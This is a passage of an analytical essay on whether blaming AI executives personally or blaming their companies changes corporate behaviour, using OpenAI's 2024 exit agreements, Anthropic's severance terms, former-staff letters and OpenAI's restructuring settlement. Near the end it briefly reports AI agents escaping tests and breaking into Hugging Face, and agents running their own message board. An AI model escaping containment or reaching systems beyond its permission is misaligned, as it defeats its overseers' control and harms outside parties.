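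The measured evidence on how personal liability affects managers comes from the nineteenth century. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England bankers between 1867 and 1880, when bank managers could lose their own property if the bank failed. New state laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law passed. Bankers who married later therefore had less to lose, and their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Wedding dates are not quite random, but it is hard to see how they could make a bank riskier except by changing what the banker stood to lose. The study is good evidence that managers take more care when their own property is at risk, but the risk of embarrassment may not have the same effect.

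### A person or the firm for the same offense

Nobody appears to have compared naming a person with naming the firm for the same offense. The press releases Johnson studied were about workplaces, and the pay studies have no comparison group of companies that reporters criticized without mentioning the chief executive. The Slovenian list included both people and companies, but they were different taxpayers with different debts. At TSB, the regulators penalized both the bank and a manager for the same failure, so nobody can tell which penalty mattered more.

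Comparing results across the studies doesn't fill the gap. Johnson's 73 percent and the zero for executive pay don't show that critics should always name the company, because the difference may come from the messenger or the subject and have little to do with the target. OSHA had an official finding behind every press release, its subject was physical danger to workers, and the 73 percent describes companies that it hadn't named. The reporters who wrote about pay had none of these advantages.

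### Which findings carry over to AI companies

Johnson's largest effect depended on many similar employers fearing they would be next. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a campaign against one has few others to influence, but those few watch one another closely and would hear of it without local newspaper coverage. The main doubt is whether they would respond by improving. A factory rarely loses customers to a competitor because it fixed a guardrail, whereas an AI company that delays a model for more testing may lose them to a rival that doesn't.

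The finding about unions may carry over to AI companies even though most AI researchers are not in unions. Researchers are scarce and can leave for a competitor, which gives them the kind of leverage that Johnson thinks made employers respond. But OpenAI's staff used that leverage in November 2023 to bring Altman back. Publicity helps workers press for what they already want, and well-paid researchers who own shares in the company have a less direct interest in delaying a release than factory workers have in guardrails.

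Founder control weakens the case for copying shareholder campaigns. Kuhnen and Niessen found the strongest responses at companies with independent boards, and a board that Zuckerberg or Musk can replace is not independent of him. The Russian study suggests that critics of such companies would do better to take the evidence to people the owner cannot outvote, such as regulators, lenders and large customers. California's attorney general and the European Commission are now among them.

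The greatest obstacle to applying these studies to AI is that much safety work is hard to observe. OSHA's inspectors counted violations, tax offices know who owes what, and American companies have to publish what they pay their chief executives. Each study could measure a response because somebody outside the company already kept the records. Outsiders can tell whether an AI company has published a system card, but they usually can't tell whether its testers had a month or a week. The pay studies show how a company might take advantage of this. Boards cut the stock options that reporters complained about and raised other pay to compensate. Similarly, an AI executive criticized over missing reports could publish them all on time while giving the testers less to do.

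## The OpenAI and Anthropic exit agreements of 2024

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up agreements that had kept former staff quiet. OpenAI did so within a week of the first news report, just as a reporter was revealing that Altman had signed some of the documents behind the policy. This is the best example in AI for supporters of blaming executives personally. Changes to contracts are also easier to check than testing schedules, because former employees can find out whether they are free to criticize a company by doing so.

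### What departing OpenAI staff had to sign

The terms became public on 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox described an exit agreement she had seen. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that it barred people who left OpenAI from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. If they refused to sign, or signed and later spoke out, they could lose all their vested equity (the shares or share-like units they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

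One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had left the company by 18 April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, a system generally as capable as people. He confirmed publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum by not signing. The equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

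Piper's second article for Vox, on 22 May, showed how OpenAI got other people to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing could affect the employee's equity and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

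Another former employee turned down the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, saying he would keep his units but could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their equity for cash. This would leave him with units he couldn't sell, while OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

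### From 17 to 23 May 2024

OpenAI did not answer Piper in time for her first article. After it appeared, a spokesperson told her that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people left without signing. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

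On Saturday 18 May, Altman apologized on X. He repeated the promise about equity, admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for canceling equity, and said that the company was already changing the papers. He called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Piper's first article had blamed OpenAI for the exit terms and had not claimed that Altman wrote or approved them, but he took personal responsibility.

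Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, became the second executive to take the blame when he apologized to staff in a message leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he added.

Meanwhile, Piper was reading the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's employee equity. She recalls finding three signatures on the signature page, all Altman's, and messaging her boss on a Sunday night, presumably 19 May.

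She published her findings on Wednesday 22 May. Kwon and Diane Yoon, a vice president who had recently left, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. The incorporation papers, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023, contained the same 60-day rule. They also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company" and choose who could take part in tender offers.

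The same day, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI also told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from theirs, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticize the employee.

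In a message to former employees on Thursday 23 May, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. On that wording, even Kokotajlo would keep his equity. Bloomberg reported that the release from non-disparagement clauses covered most former employees, but not all.

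### What Altman knew

Altman's sentence about not knowing could mean that he did not know the provision existed, or that he did not know how his staff were using it on people who left. He had signed papers containing the provision thirteen months earlier, which casts doubt on the first claim but doesn't contradict the second. Vox took him to mean the provision and asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge. Kwon replied with an apology that did not directly answer the question. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether the signatures contradicted Altman's public statements.

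Altman's signature is good evidence that he had the chance to know what the document said, but weaker evidence that he did know, because chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't read closely. Still, this one governed what was often the largest part of his employees' pay, and his was the only name on the signature page. By adding "i should have", Altman gave up the excuse that his ignorance was not his fault, which Thompson would have examined.

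On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal court to hear them in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, submitted his own three-page declaration. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quotes his view that Altman "was a person of low integrity" and had lied to staff about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. Markov concluded that Altman was probably also lying about other things, including how sincerely OpenAI held to its charter, which commits it to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit.

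According to Futurism, Altman told an all-hands meeting that he did not know about the clause, and Vox published the signed papers immediately afterwards. The meeting was probably the one on 22 May. If this account is right, the milder reading of Altman's post is harder to defend, because he denied knowing about the clause itself.

Markov's declaration adds little about what Altman had read. The Decoder quotes Markov as writing that "this course of events led me to believe" Altman had lied, so the accusation is an inference from the denial and the signatures. Vox's readers could have drawn the same inference a year earlier. Markov had interests on both sides. He had gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

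OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It responded to the brief as a whole, saying that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would not change. The public evidence from the exit agreements supports a charge of carelessness, which Altman had already admitted, but does not settle whether he lied.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Around the beginning of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar agreements and to keep them secret. He was relying on private information that he said he couldn't share. He knew of no threat to vested equity, he wrote, but he thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad. He criticized the company but did not mention Amodei or any other leader.

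Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered on the forum, and the exchange appears on LessWrong's page *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on X that the answer was the company's official position. The ID number of Clark's post dates it to 4 July 2024, so Anthropic responded within a few days.

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had by default included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, which pay departing employees in return for certain promises. Some employment contracts outside the United States also had the terms. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June because using them routinely conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against former staff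 who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. Habryka called this "a straightforward lie" because he was confident that the agreements had plainly forbidden it. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, confirmed that his was explicit, but said McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement, and that anyone who had signed one could now say so. Like OpenAI, Anthropic would still honor mutual agreements.

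Nanda had asked whether Anthropic would keep enforcing the terms against criticism unrelated to safety. He later reported that the company had released him from the whole agreement, but that its position on other people remained unclear.

Perhaps few people signed Anthropic's severance agreements, since companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off. One employee who left Anthropic in June 2023 wrote that he was not offered one.

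### What naming Altman added

OpenAI made three concessions in May 2024, and Vox had published different things about Altman before each of them.

| Concession | When OpenAI made it | What Vox had published about Altman by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses vested equity for refusing to sign | 17 to 18 May | Nothing that tied him to the exit terms |
| New exit papers | Altman said on 18 May that work was under way, and OpenAI confirmed the new terms on 22 May | Nothing at first, then his signature |
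| Release of former employees | 22 to 23 May | His signature on the incorporation papers |

When OpenAI promised not to cancel equity, Vox was still blaming only the company, and Altman had not yet posted anything. Altman may have seen other people blame him personally on social media that day, but Vox disclosed his signature after the promise, so that disclosure could not have prompted it.

The reason for the new exit papers is harder to identify. If Kwon was right that the team had noticed the provision about a month before, it did so around the time Kokotajlo left, and his refusal to sign may have drawn attention to it. If Kwon's account is accurate, some change was coming anyway. But Altman mentioned only the equity provision in his apology, and no dated draft is public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had meant to drop the ban on criticism too.

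OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement agreements is the best evidence that naming a leader works. Altman's apology had done little for people who had already signed, but four days later OpenAI released most of them. Piper had asked OpenAI about Altman's signature before she published, so the company knew the story was coming. Slovenian tax debtors likewise paid mostly before the government published their names. OpenAI announced the release after the pressure on Altman had begun, so the claim that naming him helped passes a hoop test. A causal claim must pass this test to remain plausible, but passing does not prove it.

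Other explanations pass it as well. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside OpenAI after the first article. Current employees would all face the same papers when they left, so they had a personal reason to be angry, no matter who had signed them. OpenAI began its 22 May statement by noting that it had told employees that day, and it sent the message to former staff the next day. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the company was at least as worried about the people who still worked there as about Altman's reputation.

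OpenAI also had legal reasons to retreat. According to Longterm Wiki, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that OpenAI had illegally used such agreements to keep employees from reporting safety concerns to federal regulators. The complaint came too late to have caused the release, but OpenAI's lawyers could have seen the risk in May, once the text of the agreements was public.

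Publication also made the agreements much less valuable to OpenAI. A secret ban on criticism protects a company's reputation because outsiders assume that former staff who stay silent are content. After 17 May, that silence looked like the result of a threat. In the toy model, the benefit of keeping the agreements had therefore fallen sharply before anyone showed that Altman had signed anything.

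Fortune (2024) reported on 23 May that Altman was also facing a complaint from the actor Scarlett Johansson that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers, and news that OpenAI had not given its long-term safety team the computing power it had promised. Both leaders of that team had just resigned. A company in that position might give up a contract it could no longer defend simply to reduce bad press.

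If Vox had found only Lightcap's and Kwon's signatures, OpenAI would probably still have released former employees from the contract, though perhaps later or on narrower terms. Its staff would still have been angry, the contract would still have been public, and its apology would still have left former employees bound by it. At most, the evidence supports the claim that naming Altman made the release faster or broader.

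Altman's comment that he was "genuinely embarrassed" does not establish that blaming him personally led OpenAI to release its former staff. He wrote it four days before Vox published his signature, and it explains his apology better than the release. No private message made public links the release to the coverage of him.

The attention to Altman made the story partly about whether he had told the truth, because he had made a claim about his own knowledge that reporters could check. Releasing former employees from their agreements could not settle that question, which still mattered to Markov eleven months later, long after the contracts had changed.

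### Comparing the two companies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Departing employees, as standard practice | Mainly people who took severance pay |
| What they could lose | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Severance pay |
| Whom critics blamed | The company, then Altman as well | The company |
| When the company says it began to act | About April 2024 | 1 June 2024 |
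| Time from first public report to release | Five or six days | A few days |
| What remained in force | Mutual agreements | Mutual agreements, and possibly others on subjects besides safety |

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed down in less than a week, although critics had targeted only OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by name. The simplest reading is that naming him was unnecessary, because criticism of Anthropic as a company was enough to change the same kind of contract.

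The comparison is unfair to supporters of naming because Anthropic had already seen what happened to OpenAI. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic began removing its terms on 1 June, nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former employees and about a month before Habryka posted. If the date is right, Habryka's criticism did not start the change, and OpenAI's embarrassment is the most obvious explanation for it. Johnson found the same pattern among workplaces near one that OSHA had named. Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first would also have made it hard to defend terms that OpenAI had just disowned.

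Habryka and the others on the forum directed their criticism at the company, and it still seems to have won what mattered most to former staff. Anthropic had apparently been revising its templates without telling the public. It did not announce that people who had already signed could speak until after the forum criticism, and Nanda got his full release after asking a pointed question in public. These were also easy concessions for Anthropic, which had never put anyone's equity at stake and was already dropping the terms.

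None of this shows that it mattered whether critics blamed Altman or OpenAI. Anthropic could have learned the same lesson from a scandal that did not involve Altman, as long as OpenAI had published the same apology and released the same people. OpenAI's influence on Anthropic is evidence that publicity works, but it would support personal blame only if OpenAI would not have taken those steps without it.

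The two companies are also hard to compare because they differ too much in what their former employees stood to lose, and because Anthropic had six weeks between the two disclosures to prepare.

### Whether the changes held

At first it was hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept its word. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post written soon after the release, noted that few people had publicly confirmed that the company had freed them from their non-disparagement agreements. The title refers to a method some internet companies have used to reveal secret warrants without breaking the order. They state on their websites that they have never received one, then delete the statement if one arrives. Similarly, former employees who are free to speak can say so, so silence may mean that someone is still bound.

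Former employees may also have stayed silent for innocent reasons, since many people who leave a company don't want to discuss it. Forum users guessed that the exception for mutual agreements covered only a few senior people, perhaps including Anthropic founders who had come from OpenAI. If so, OpenAI may not have released some of the people who knew most about the company.

Former employees soon supplied better evidence by criticizing OpenAI openly, first in the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 and then in the court brief of April 2025. Markov is the most telling example. In a federal court declaration, he accused the chief executive of lying, even though much of his own savings was still in OpenAI equity. Under the old agreement, a single sentence of that declaration could have cost him all of that equity. By then the release was at or near the top of the response scale, because OpenAI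 had left its former staff free to speak while it was trying to restructure and Musk was suing to stop it.

There appears to be no public report that either company has since brought back the old terms. The evidence for Anthropic is thinner because it rests mainly on the company's own statements and a few forum comments. If the companies have kept their word this year, California's new protection for some safety staff may be part of the reason.

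The 2024 changes protect only former employees, and they cover criticism but not the disclosure of confidential information. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers said that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended it as a response to a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The three researchers could complain in public after losing their jobs, which the agreement of May 2024 would have forbidden. Colleagues still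 at OpenAI could lose their salaries if they made the same complaint.

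## Letters from former staff and The OpenAI Files

Former OpenAI employees soon used their freedom to criticize the company. Between June 2024 and April 2025, groups of them appealed to the whole AI industry, asked a federal court to hear them and urged two attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring. In June 2025, two watchdog groups compiled much of what former staff had said into The OpenAI Files, which made Altman's integrity one of its main subjects. OpenAI changed its restructuring plan during the same months, so the dates help show which critics could have influenced the change.

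### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their exit agreements. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

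The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An engineer who exposed a dangerous but legal shortcut might therefore have no protection. They asked companies to accept four principles:

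- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no punishing critics through their vested equity
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- a culture in which staff can also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

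They accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first. William Saunders, who signed the letter, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that he wanted people's concerns to be addressed without anyone having to trust the company to handle them alone.

The signatories named no executive and addressed their demands to all advanced AI companies. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members. The statement Axios quoted did not commit OpenAI to any of the four principles. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond.

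Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter said little about what safe development would look like. In the accompanying New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Still, a company can easily agree with a general appeal for openness and do nothing. Two months later, Warren and Trahan raised what seems to be the same Bing episode with Altman.

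### What happened to the four principles

OpenAI had already met most of the letter's first principle by dropping its non-disparagement terms in May, and Anthropic says it had started removing similar terms three days before the letter appeared. Nanda signed the letter and later pressed Anthropic about those terms, but that doesn't show that the letter influenced the company.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers part of the second principle through anonymous internal channels and protection for some safety staff, but it gives no role to an independent expert organization. It also does not protect disclosures to the public, so it falls well short of the third and fourth principles. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers over the handling of sensitive information, the kind of case the signatories had in mind when they wrote the fourth principle.

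The overlap in content is weak evidence that the letter influenced the law. The law took effect nineteen months after the letter, and lawmakers had other reasons to protect whistleblowers, including the exit agreements themselves.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston runs, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, now legally binding in California, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered an episode in which OpenAI's agents ran their own message board. He wanted broader laws that would apply "regardless of which company" had the next incident.

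### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and investors could earn at most 100 times their stake. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would get shares and spend its money on causes such as health care and education.

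The restructuring plan grew out of Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, according to an Associated Press story carried by Audacy, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors disliked a structure in which a nonprofit board could remove the chief executive overnight. If that account is right, Altman's dismissal, the harshest sanction anyone has imposed on him personally, led to a plan that would have taken control away from the board that dismissed him.

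Critics saw the restructuring as a safety lapse because OpenAI had promised to put its mission ahead of profit. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. While the nonprofit was in charge, its directors had a legal duty to pursue that mission, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the duty. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, and only large shareholders can sue them for neglecting it.

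### The court brief

On 11 April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the twelve former employees' request to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy. As Goldman reported, they argued that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them to the company. Their case was about what OpenAI owed the public, except for Todor Markov's declaration, which was about Altman's honesty.

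A brief of this kind gives a judge arguments to consider but makes no demand that a company can meet. The former employees wanted the court to reject OpenAI's motions to dismiss the case. OpenAI answered that it would keep the nonprofit and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. Markov did work there, but that did not address whether directors who had to weigh profits could still put the mission first.

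### The letter to the attorneys general

Six days later, ten former OpenAI employees joined law professors, nonprofits and three Nobel laureates in a letter to Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. They made it public on 23 April as Not for Private Gain (2025). Five of the ten had also joined the court brief. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who helped organize the letter, told the Associated Press that he was ultimately worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". Another signatory was Luigi Zingales, who had found that Russian companies backed down when press coverage brought in regulators.

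They asked Bonta and Jennings to stop the planned restructuring, keep the nonprofit in control, and get answers to thirteen questions about who had decided on the restructuring and why. They also wanted a board with enough independence, staff and information to resist management. They wrote that any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision should lose their seat, but did not name anyone.

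The letter refers to Altman throughout, mostly to cite his own statements as evidence. Six of its sections open with his words, including a 2017 statement that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In May 2023 he told Congress that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and he listed the safeguards. The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn those safeguards into obstacles.

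That question is embarrassing for Altman, but it isn't an accusation of lying, since he might have changed his mind for good reasons. The signatories did make one personal accusation, in a list of six complaints about OpenAI's record. They contrasted his public support for limiting the world's computing power with his private efforts to arrange a huge expansion of it. The other five complaints concerned the company, or the company and its leaders together, so the letter as a whole is directed at the company.

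Some readers took the letter to be aimed at Altman rather than OpenAI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the restructuring "Altman's for-profit plan" and wrote that the signatories wanted the attorneys general to demand answers from him. In the letter, the signatories complained that OpenAI had not given the answers.

OpenAI's spokesperson again pointed out that some former employees worked at Anthropic. In *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, Goldman (2025) included the group's correction that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed this letter worked there.

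### The decision of 5 May 2025

On 5 May, 18 days after the date of the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of its business. This was the signatories' main request. But a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups had also petitioned Bonta on 9 April, mainly about whether the nonprofit would get a fair price for what it gave up.

More importantly, Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before either letter, in response to news of the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the May decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The dates support her account, though an elected official has an obvious reason to claim credit. OpenAI also needed both states' approval, and Goldman reported that it had to finish restructuring by the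 end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. A regulator could have cost it a great deal of money just by delaying the decision.

The concession was smaller than it first looked. In a follow-up later in May, Not for Private Gain (2025) called it a possible step in the right direction and a sign that the nonprofit's board was responsive to outside concerns. But by default the commercial company's directors would still have to balance the mission against profit, even if the nonprofit had chosen them. OpenAI had also confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. The finance chief of SoftBank, which was leading the funding round, said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed", according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

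In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers took a harder line with the company's critics, telling Bonta that the coalition's petition contained "serious misconceptions". Obsolete counted nearly twenty mentions of Musk in the 13-page letter and thought the lawyers were trying to discredit independent critics by associating them with him. A leader of the nonprofit coalition and the organizers of Not for Private Gain both objected to the suggested link to Musk. The organizers said they had no funding from OpenAI's competitors and that none of their signatories worked for one.

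### How the watchdogs compiled The OpenAI Files

The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files* (The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, 2025) on 18 June, more than six weeks after OpenAI agreed to keep nonprofit control, so it can't have caused that decision. The two groups also criticize the decision, writing that the nonprofit's board might no longer have all the authority it needs to hold the company to its mission.

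Field reports in *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* that Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month turning it into a report. The resulting website has more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. It uses more than 200 sources, including corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and news stories.

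Johnston called The OpenAI Files an "archival project" and told Field that he wanted readers to draw their own conclusions. But Haworth, who published it with him, had already accused Altman in the press release of repeatedly lying to board members. A collection of documents can be useful even if some of its allegations are wrong, but a critic who says that Altman lied has to prove it.

The two groups say they received no money or help from Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other competitor of OpenAI. Some of the people they quote do work for competitors, though. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in 2024. He knew OpenAI well when he complained, the week he resigned, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but his move to a competitor is still relevant to readers.

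### The four parts of the Files

The part on the restructuring is the least personal and the most closely tied to law. The OpenAI Files compares OpenAI's 2019 promise that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally" with its December 2024 plan to balance the public benefit with shareholders' interests. It argues that investors made their money conditional on the change and so gained the kind of influence the original structure was meant to prevent. Anyone can check most of this against OpenAI's own statements.

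A second part, headed "CEO Integrity", is about Altman. The Files quote Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, as saying that she did not feel comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. They also quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, who doubted that Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button". Both quotations had appeared in The Atlantic a month earlier. The Files also cite a December 2023 Washington Post report that senior employees had described Altman to the board as psychologically abusive.

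These are serious opinions about his fitness for the job from people who worked closely with him. None of them mentions a model that he released too early or a test that he cut short. Even if they are all correct, a claim about a safety decision he made would need other evidence.

The OpenAI Files accuses OpenAI of secrecy and of neglecting safety as it hurried to sell new models. Its main evidence is the exit agreement that Vox revealed in May 2024. OpenAI had already released most of the people bound by it by June 2025, so the agreement was mainly evidence of past conduct.

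The last part deals with conflicts of interest. Field found it a prominent theme that executives and directors stood to gain from OpenAI's success. The OpenAI Files lists companies that its authors believe Altman has invested in and that do business with OpenAI or have discussed doing so, such as Reddit, the energy company Helion and the payments company Stripe. Warren and Trahan had raised the same concern in August 2024, with a shorter list.

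*New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) noted that much of the information in The OpenAI Files had already appeared in the press. The Files added charts, including best guesses at OpenAI's corporate structure and Altman's investments. A regulator might find such a collection convenient, because a dozen odd business deals are harder to explain away than one. But repetition can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. A reader who finds three articles in one place may count them as three independent sources, even if they all rely on the same former director.

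### What the Files asked for and how OpenAI answered

The OpenAI Files groups its reforms under responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. It calls for organizational structures that make OpenAI manage risks and keep its commitments, and for binding promises to distribute the benefits of AI widely. It also calls for holding leaders to an unusually high ethical standard and vetting them carefully for integrity and conflicts of interest. Its summary of the reforms does not call for Altman's dismissal, though a leader who fitted its description of him would probably fail the vetting.

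As with other attacks on his character, Altman could take no single step that would end the complaint. OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan, which is level 0 on the scale of responses. The Right to Warn letter had at least drawn a statement. The Midas Project says it later joined an open letter that had seven questions about the restructuring and collected more than 10,000 signatures. Johnston also received a subpoena in August, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

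### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI settled with both states on largely the same terms, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and in Delaware's statement a day later. Not for Private Gain had listed six safeguards in the old structure, which provide a way to measure how much the attorneys general recovered.

| Safeguard in the old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 | Terms of October 2025 |
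|---|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | No by default | Yes, on safety and security only |
| Leaders have a duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default | Partly |
| Investors' profits have a cap | Reportedly no | No | No |
| Most directors are independent | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default | No such term |
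| OpenAI will stop competing and help a safer project that is close to AGI | Unknown | Unknown | Kept through the company's charter |

On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors must now consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI wrote this rule into the company's certificate of incorporation, as the organizers had suggested in May, although they wanted the mission to come first in every decision.

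The attorneys general also secured ways to monitor OpenAI. The company must give California 21 days' notice before any change of control or of its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. California can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense and take disputes to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

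OpenAI had already given its safety committee the power to halt a release in September 2024. The attorneys general added protections for the committee by requiring that it stay with the nonprofit, that its chair not sit on the commercial board, and that OpenAI warn California before materially changing its powers.

Some critics thought the states had settled for too little. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported complaints that the deal was full of holes. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had ever seen it impose its values on the commercial side.

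Later evidence partly answers Weissman. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that nobody had resisted. This would reach level 3 if outsiders could check it, but they don't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

In a September update, Not for Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had their own staff. OpenAI's main safety framework, unchanged since April 2025, still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The group could not tell whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The group also complained that Kolter was still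 the only director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's arrival that month appears to have met the requirement for a second such director, shortly before the deadline.

### Matching the changes to the demands

| Change | Date | Earlier demand | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | 5 May 2025 | Letter to the attorneys general, April 2025 | Delaware had been reviewing the plan since October 2024 |
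| The nonprofit can remove the company's directors | OpenAI confirmed it on 15 May 2025 | Not for Private Gain's follow-up, May 2025 | The demand and the answer came at almost the same time |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | 27–28 October 2025 | The same letter and follow-up | Narrower than the signatories wanted |
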